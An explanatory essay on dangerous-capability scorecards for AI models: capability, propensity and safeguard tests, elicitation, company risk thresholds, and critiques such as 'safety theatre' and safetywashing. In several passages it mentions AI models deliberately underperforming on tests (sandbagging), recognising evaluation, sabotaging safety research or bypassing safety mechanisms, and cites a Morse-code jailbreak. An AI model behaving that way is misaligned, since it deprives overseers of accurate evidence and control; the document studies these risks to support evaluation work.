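# Scorecards for dangerous AI capabilities, and how to keep them from giving false assurance

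## What capability scorecards measure, and when a test is theatre

A capability scorecard is a published summary of how an artificial intelligence (AI) model performed on tests for dangerous abilities, given as scores, levels or grades. The models are general-purpose systems, like those behind chatbots, that write text and computer code and increasingly operate other software. The companies that build them run tests before release, and government bodies and independent organisations, many of them non-profits, run their own. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations that the institute, a government body, has carried out since November 2023.

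*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. If a poor test yields a reassuring score, those decisions rest partly on false assurance.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Evaluators measure three properties separately, because a model that can do harm will not necessarily do it, and a model that would refuse an ordinary user may still comply with a determined one. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and access limits prevent misuse.

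The distinction between capability and propensity goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which described "dangerous capability" and "alignment" evaluations. The paper also proposed a rule for combining them, under which a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Under this rule, capability is assessed first, and developers then need evidence about behaviour or safeguards to justify releasing a model that has those capabilities.

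Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of a capability test. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and in 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. The result shows that the model has the skill, but not whether it would attack a real network without instructions or whether the public version would help a criminal who asked.

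A model's skill at deception is easy to confuse with its propensity to deceive. Shevlane and colleagues list the skills: composing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a person, and keeping track of what to withhold. A model could have all of these skills and never use them. In April 2026, the institute evaluated whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This was a test of propensity, since almost any model that can write good code can also write bad code.

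*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (the same body, under the name it used until February 2025), describes tests of agents. These systems make longer plans, work with some independence and use tools such as web browsers and databases. A simple capability test gives an agent a real software project with a reported fault and checks whether the agent repairs it. A propensity test in the same setting would record whether the agent also did anything it had not been asked to do.

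Tests in biology also measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the means they already had. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a design in which novices work through a simulated sequence of the steps in a weapons scenario. Some have the model and others have only conventional resources, and the difference in their success rates is the uplift. Cheaper designs test a single "bottleneck", a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, or compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe.

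Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, but it makes sense to treat safeguards separately because many of them, such as account bans and input and output filters, sit outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan suffice. Reassessment matters because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

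In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed why a model's knowledge and refusal scores need to be read together. They first tested four models, all since superseded, on chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger the models' filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be weapon maker might send. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would not have separated o1 from GPT-4o, which complied far more often. If the team had measured only refusals, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have looked similar, although anyone who stole o1 and removed its refusals would have a much better-informed assistant. The team had no access to versions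 without safeguards and called its cut-offs for concern (60% accuracy, 20% compliance) arbitrary, so the exercise illustrates a method rather than rating the products.

Of the three, propensity has the least developed methods. In the standard statistical model of ability, the chance of success rises with the gap between a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. But with a tendency such as caution, either too little or too much can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound and estimates where a model's tendency lies in relation to them. Its first benchmarks covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Differences in these tendencies predicted differences in performance between models of similar ability.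 That result is useful, but it is still some way from measuring a disposition to deceive. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds test items for the same approach.

### Elicitation

A dangerous-capability score is meant to show the most a model can do. Testers can find that maximum only through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, extra training, or a larger computing budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats any capability claim that omits these details as applying only to the configuration tested. It cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results far more than changing the model version.

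Even careful studies usually don't draw out the most a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave models more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), condensed the working record when it grew long, and let the models resubmit answers. They used a single harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) and left out more elaborate search methods, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what this kind of scaling can achieve.

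The Frontier Model Forum describes industry practice as matching the testing effort to the adversary. If a capable group could remove a model's refusals, the developer should test a "low-refusal" version, because a model that refuses a virology question may still be able to answer it. Testers should also check whether a failure reflects a real limit of ability or a poor prompt or broken tool. And they should leave a margin for techniques that outsiders will discover in the months after release, or give the result an expiry date.

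An average over many attempts can also mislead, by understating what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that judging the frontier requires best-case performance, with a person stepping in if, say, a CAPTCHA blocks the agent. It also points out that benchmark scores may overstate ability on messier work, because a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used to train a model. For a safety test, underestimating ability is the more serious mistake because it can let a dangerous model through.

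### Scoring a model and grading a company

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and include its safety tests. Many also set thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A system card usually gives the result and the developer's conclusion, but details of how companies reached their results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

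Some scorecards grade companies rather than models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the written policies in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. One policy, for example, states that findings from external evaluators should enter the final assessment "when available", and a grader can judge how firm that commitment is. The grade doesn't measure what the company's latest model can do. If a scorecard combined policy quality and model capability into a single number, a reader couldn't distinguish a company with an admirable policy that is about to release a dangerous model from a company with no policy that only ever builds weak ones.

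### From security theater to safety theatre

The security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls in *Entries Tagged "security theater"* that he coined "security theater" in 2003 for measures that look as if they are doing something but are not. Popik's *Security Theater*, a collection of early printed uses, links the phrase to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* and includes a use from the *Toronto Star* of 1 September 2003.

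Most of the examples of security theatre came from the response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) cited photo ID checks in office lobbies, which had no clear bearing on whether a visitor was dangerous, and National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns.

Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, partly defended security theatre, using the example of a maternity ward that put radio tags on newborns. Abductions were very rare, about 1 birth in 375,000, so the tags did little for security, but they calmed parents whose fear exceeded the danger. He argued that theatre is tolerable when it brings people's feeling of security closer to the reality. This defence is hard to apply to AI, because the hospital knew the abduction rate before it bought the tags, whereas the size of the danger from a new AI model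 is unknown and the test is supposed to reveal it.

The phrase "security theatre" reached AI testing through a debate about red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its flaws. A US executive order had mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling who should do it, how, or what should follow. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only half the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

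Feffer and colleagues made a narrower criticism than their subtitle suggests. They argued that using red-teaming to answer every regulatory worry about safety "verges on security theater". But they also found that in every case it had uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they recommended doing more of it, with better structure. A Microsoft team conceded part of this criticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about such work and responded with case studies and recommendations.

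### A definition that can be checked

A test is theatre unless a dangerous model would probably fail it (detection) and a failure would change a decision (consequence). These conditions make "theatre" a claim that can be checked rather than just an insult. Schneier's own examples each lack one of them. Terrorists have identity cards, so an ID check doesn't detect them. A soldier without bullets might spot an attacker but be unable to stop him.

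Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives detection a number. Let d be the share of models that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and s the share of safe models that pass. Then

chance of danger after a pass = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s].

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are dangerous and that safe models pass 95% of the time. Nobody has measured either figure. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, and 760 of the safe ones would pass.

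| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 30% | 140 | 15.6% | 60% |
| 5% | 190 | 20% | 20% |

If a model passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, the risk that it is dangerous falls to about an eighth of its starting value. If the test catches only 5% of dangerous models and also fails 5% of safe ones, a pass leaves the risk unchanged. A scorecard would show the same "pass" in both cases.

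If a model fails the test in the middle row, the estimated chance that it is dangerous triples, from 20% to 60%. That gives evaluators good reason to run the test, but a pass is almost no evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum also advises caution with negative results, because they may reflect the experiment's design rather than a limit of the model. "Probably fail" is a low bar, since a test that catches just half of dangerous models still leaves an 11.6% chance of danger after a pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be.

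A long list of passes doesn't establish that a model is safe either. Two tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models would bring the figure down to about 12% if their misses were independent. If both tests miss the same models, for example because those models recognise when they are being tested, passing the second test barely lowers the figure further.

When judging whether a test has consequences, "decision" should be read broadly. It includes delaying a release, restricting access, adding a filter, securing the model against theft and changing how the developer trains it. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, and the developer did not decide against release in any of them. That alone does not make the exercises theatre, because the developers proposed or adopted various fixes. But outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes dealt with the problems, and the researchers warned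 that red-teaming could be reduced to "an approval-stamping process". Test results did change what several companies did in 2025, although they stopped no releases. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to block the release. Their list of questions for future exercises would expose much of this. Before testing, the team would state what level of risk is acceptable and what would count as success. Afterwards, it would record who must carry out the fixes, how anyone will check that the fixes work, and who is accountable if they do not.

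## The case for testing models against danger thresholds

Supporters of capability testing argue that developers need a warning before a dangerous ability reaches the public and that tests give the best warning available, though they do not claim that tests can prove a model safe. They also argue that precautions should grow with what models can do. Rules strict enough for a very dangerous future model would burden developers of weaker models for little benefit, and looser rules would become inadequate as models grew more dangerous.

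The plan goes back to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities and let the results guide decisions about training and release. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the principle "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve developers, lists capability thresholds first among the shared features.

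### From a threat to a safeguard

The process starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to do harm, what steps they would take, and where the system would make a difference. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests starting from the worst outcomes and from precedents such as NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack. The developer then writes a scenario covering the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques and the likely damage, and looks for the steps that stop most attackers today. Help with an easy step changes little, so the developer mainly tests whether the system can help with the hard ones.

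A threshold specifies the level of ability a model would need to make the scenario possible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of these paths. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but more computing doesn't always mean more danger. They could also use estimates of the likelihood and size of the harm, which would address danger directly, but nobody can make such estimates reliably. The Frontier Model Forum presents ability as the compromise that most companies have chosen.

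Testers then start with the tests that take the least time and money. Question sets on practical biology or software repair are quick to run, and developers can also track how well a partly trained model predicts scientific text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a new model that scores consistently below one already judged safe may need no further testing. Otherwise, testers move on to bottleneck tests, and then to expert red-teaming or an uplift study if they find no remaining bottleneck. These stages often overlap.

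This order saves effort but relies heavily on the first comparison. A model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, and still score lower than its predecessor on older benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants specialists to judge whether a new ability changes the threat, regardless of the scores.

Developers also need a safety margin, because models improve between full assessments. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold after a model has crossed it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That may be sensible, but outsiders can judge the change only if they know about it.

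Nobody has a good method for deciding how wide the margin should be. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The first model would not have triggered an alert set at 50%, and the second would have triggered it too late. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model to the threshold. In a 2024 review on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded that its techniques could not predict this confidently and that it had relied on rough predictions.

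The last step is to respond when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the rules for OpenAI's two levels. A system that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. At Google DeepMind, a model at a critical level needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model.

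Developers can restrict a model that crosses a danger threshold without withholding it entirely. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Supporters see this as an advantage of thresholds because defenders get the tool while the public does not.

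### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in effect since July. Google DeepMind's framework dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

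| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2: stands in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
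| Cyberattacks | No entry in the table of thresholds | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so without people against many hardened critical systems, or carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Deception or loss of control | Systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe | No threshold, but a research category | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out serious damage to human control |

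The three companies' biological thresholds have the most in common. All ask whether the model lets people do something they could not do before, but they use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, with a world in which the best models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because, if developers compared each model only with last year's, the whole industry could pass the threshold in small steps without any single model appearing to cross it. DeepMind does consider competitors later, when deciding whether to accept a risk, and may judge that a release adds little danger if other public models are as capable and have weaker protections.

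CB-2 is the most detailed of the biological thresholds. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but none of the few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Evaluators therefore know that the model would have to replace a world-leading specialist, though no laboratory could run the full test.

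For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum finds two thresholds in most company policies. A model crosses the first when it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it completes an attack from start to finish on its own. OpenAI's wording is mostly about how independently the model acts and how well the target is defended. DeepMind specifies the scale of harm but not the attacker or the target. Meta sets a threshold at automated compromise of a company-sized network with fully patched software and multi-factor login, a setup that a tester could come close to building.

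Anthropic is the exception, because the table in version 3.4 of its policy has no entry on destructive cyber operations. The Forum's comparison quotes such an entry, but it was published less than two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic can still test its models' hacking skills and respond to what it finds, but readers of the table cannot tell in advance which safeguards a given level of skill would require.

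None of the companies treats deception quite as it treats biological weapons. OpenAI puts autonomous replication, sandbagging and the bypassing of safety mechanisms in its "Research Categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as areas with limited understanding or inadequate tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes alignment testing and close monitoring among its protections for internal use, but the Research Categories have no High or Critical level for a result to cross. DeepMind does have a level, which leads to periodic risk assessments that include the company's own use of the model, but it does not require the safety case that a critical level would.

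Anthropic's thresholds depend on both a model's abilities and its circumstances, and the company calls them "capability or usage" thresholds. A model with moderate skill at subterfuge might be harmless in a chat window but dangerous inside an AI company, where it could influence how its successors are trained and tested. The same model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable if its owner gave it more access, and a score from a pre-release test cannot reflect that change.

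### When a developer can no longer rule out danger

While models are weak, a developer can argue that they are safe because they can't do serious harm. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed a model's release if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place. But some models are neither clearly below a threshold nor demonstrably above it.

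When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. These include filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft of the model.

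Under precautionary activation, a developer adopts stronger safeguards unless it can rule danger out. An unclear result just before launch is therefore enough to bring them in, without waiting for a long uplift study to settle the matter. If the developer had to prove danger before acting, the same result would favour release with ordinary safeguards. Under the precautionary rule, a pass on a test that misses most dangerous models would be too weak to justify lighter protection.

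OpenAI did the same. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in July, as a precaution, it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Axios reported that by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its top level, Critical, in August 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security while testing continued. On 1 September, after further evaluations, its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. The provisional judgement came 25 days before the firm one, which is the kind of early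 warning that supporters promise. But this is a single case, and OpenAI made both judgements itself.

Anthropic's earlier approach to biology was precautionary, but it judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, according to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, in *CB Threat Models*. The model could supply specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Once a developer's leading models have crossed CB-1, that threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and what matters for each new release is how close it comes to CB-2.

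A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold does not always act as if it has. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Rather than declare the threshold crossed as a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. The report contained much of the analysis that Anthropic would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold, but the decision about the threshold still rested on the company's judgement.

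### Whether vague thresholds can still work

Critics object that a company can interpret words like "significantly" to suit itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what level of uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that this makes companies hard to compare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything. Anthropic also found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

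Supporters reply that a precise test fixed in advance may soon be the wrong test. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its experience in 2024 helps explain why. The company finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, and it replaced some placeholder tasks with others that it considered stronger evidence. The delay broke the letter of its policy and the replacements arguably did too, but both changes probably made the results more informative. Afterwards it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. But a company could use the same freedom to drop a test that was about to produce an unwelcome result. A public record of what changed and why makes this easier to catch, and Anthropic publishes one for its policy.

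The wording of a threshold can also improve with use. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether this meant progress itself or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic has since clarified that it meant progress and added an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. Doubling the yearly gain instead would give only 18 and set the threshold far too low.

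A clearer threshold may also be harder to cross. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version of CB-2 concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist to cross the threshold. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a capable team without replacing the specialist seems more likely to cross the old threshold than the new one. CB-2 results from before and after the change may therefore not be directly comparable.

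Acting early makes the exact position of a threshold less important, and this is the best answer to the charge that thresholds are vague. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and several other companies have intermediate levels that trigger action. If precautions are already in place, experts who disagree about whether uplift is "significant" need not settle the question before release.

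This works well for a threshold like CB-1, because the safeguards exist and filters on weapons questions inconvenience most users little. It works less well for higher thresholds. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models at roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, so that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to steal them. That protection is expensive, which gives a company a reason to want firm proof before it acts. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, and in version 3.0 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

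Some supporters accept that companies should not be the only judges of their own thresholds. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. At the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law to that effect, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The law would require developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model, have government agencies or licensed organisations test the model, and allow regulators to block its training or release.

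## The case that present tests mislead

Critics disagree about whether present tests understate or overstate danger. Some argue that a hazardous model can pass. Others argue that a model can do well on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. Both may be right, because different tests can err in different directions. Both also object that developers publish scores without showing how those scores relate to harm.

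### Why a low score proves less than a high one

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. This argument works only if a low score means low ability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that failing a test does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a model may fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions.

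If every success on a test is genuine, the model's true ability is at least as high as its score. A score above the level at which the ability becomes dangerous therefore shows danger, but a model that scores below that level may still have the dangerous ability. To conclude that the model is safe, testers also need an upper limit on how much ability they failed to bring out, and the score plus that limit must still fall below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody has a principled way to find this limit, because more training, better tools or a new way of prompting may turn failures into successes.

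Their main example shows how large g can be. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write past the memory set aside for some data. The same model exploited 71% in one attempt, and all of them in several, after Project Naptime built better software around it. A developer with an alarm threshold of 50% would have passed the model on the first result.

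High scores also need checking, because a success may not be genuine. A model can score above its true ability if it saw the answers during training or exploited a fault in the scoring.

Misuse is easier to test for than harm from a model acting on its own. Testers only have to find more of the model's abilities than any attacker could, and a developer can help by giving them a version that has had no safety training or letting them retrain the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, provided that nobody steals the model, since a thief would have the same advantages. They see no similar approach for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester thought to look for or deliberately do badly on tests. Retraining can counter this sandbagging when people have examples of the right answers, but not when the model's ability exceeds anything people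 could demonstrate.

### The assumptions behind a pass

According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a developer that treats a low score as evidence of safety must assume that its experts have thought of every relevant route to harm, that its testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability, and that the tasks are good proxies. Nobody can run a real attack as a test, so testers set an easier task and infer that a model that fails it could not manage the attack. This inference holds only if every version of the attack depends on the tested skill. A model that fails a test of writing new malware, for example, might still manage an attack that uses stolen passwords.

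Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions that a developer relies on when it uses today's results to judge its next model. For instance, warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability does, and enough training must separate the two for a scheduled test to fall between them. The sudden jump in the hacking scores of OpenAI's models in 2025 and Anthropic's trouble with its scaling buffer give some support to their doubts about such assumptions.

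Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, so their rule would halt much work on frontier models now. A reader can accept their logic and still reject that standard, because a test that catches most dangerous models is useful even if passing it doesn't prove a model is safe. But nobody has measured what share of dangerous models developers' tests catch, so nobody knows how much reassurance a pass should give.

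The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Barnett and Thiergart would stop a developer that cannot make its case, whereas a plain threshold lets the developer continue until a test shows danger. Precautionary activation falls between the two, because doubt triggers safeguards but does not stop the work.

### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

A developer could answer part of this criticism without running new tests by stating which result would have changed its conclusion. The 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly left this out. They often did not explain how their scores led to their conclusions, even when the scores were high.

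OpenAI's report on its o3 model is the clearest case in biology. It gives results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI called the test close to saturation, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were on the verge of doing so. It didn't explain why expert-level answers fell short of that threshold or what result would have crossed it.

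One reason OpenAI gave for ruling out dangerous cybersecurity ability was that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI never said what share would count as sufficient, so readers could not tell whether the unsolved 30% contained the skills that matter in a real attack. OpenAI also reported that its models could not get through realistic simulated networks unless testers supplied code for the solution, which is better evidence that their ability was limited.

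Outsiders also had little way to judge how well developers had elicited their models' abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's result on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

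In later reports, companies have answered the criticism mainly by giving their models higher capability ratings. Once OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, it no longer had to explain why expert-level results counted as safe. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity had the same effect. But the lack of an explanation can still matter whenever a company says its model has not crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic was candid about its doubts when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but readers can't learn from those doubts which result would have changed its judgment.

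### When a safety score measures general ability

A test can also measure something real but be mislabeled. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer can raise safety scores by training a larger model and present the gain in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. That one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and each model's position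 along it became its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark. They reversed safety scales where needed so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A rank correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

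| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
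| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks mostly tracked ability. It was hard to predict which ones would, and sometimes it depended on the scoring formula. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is one example. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 99% sure and right 90% of the time. Only the first is well calibrated. For models like these, the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The first model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second gets 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098. The second model scores better despite its overconfidence because it gets more answers right. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation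 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations are probably stronger than they would be among similar leading models, because the models tested ranged from tiny ones to the best open models of early 2024. A benchmark that tracks ability may still measure something worth having, since a more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But the developer can't use a better score on it to claim credit for special work on safety.

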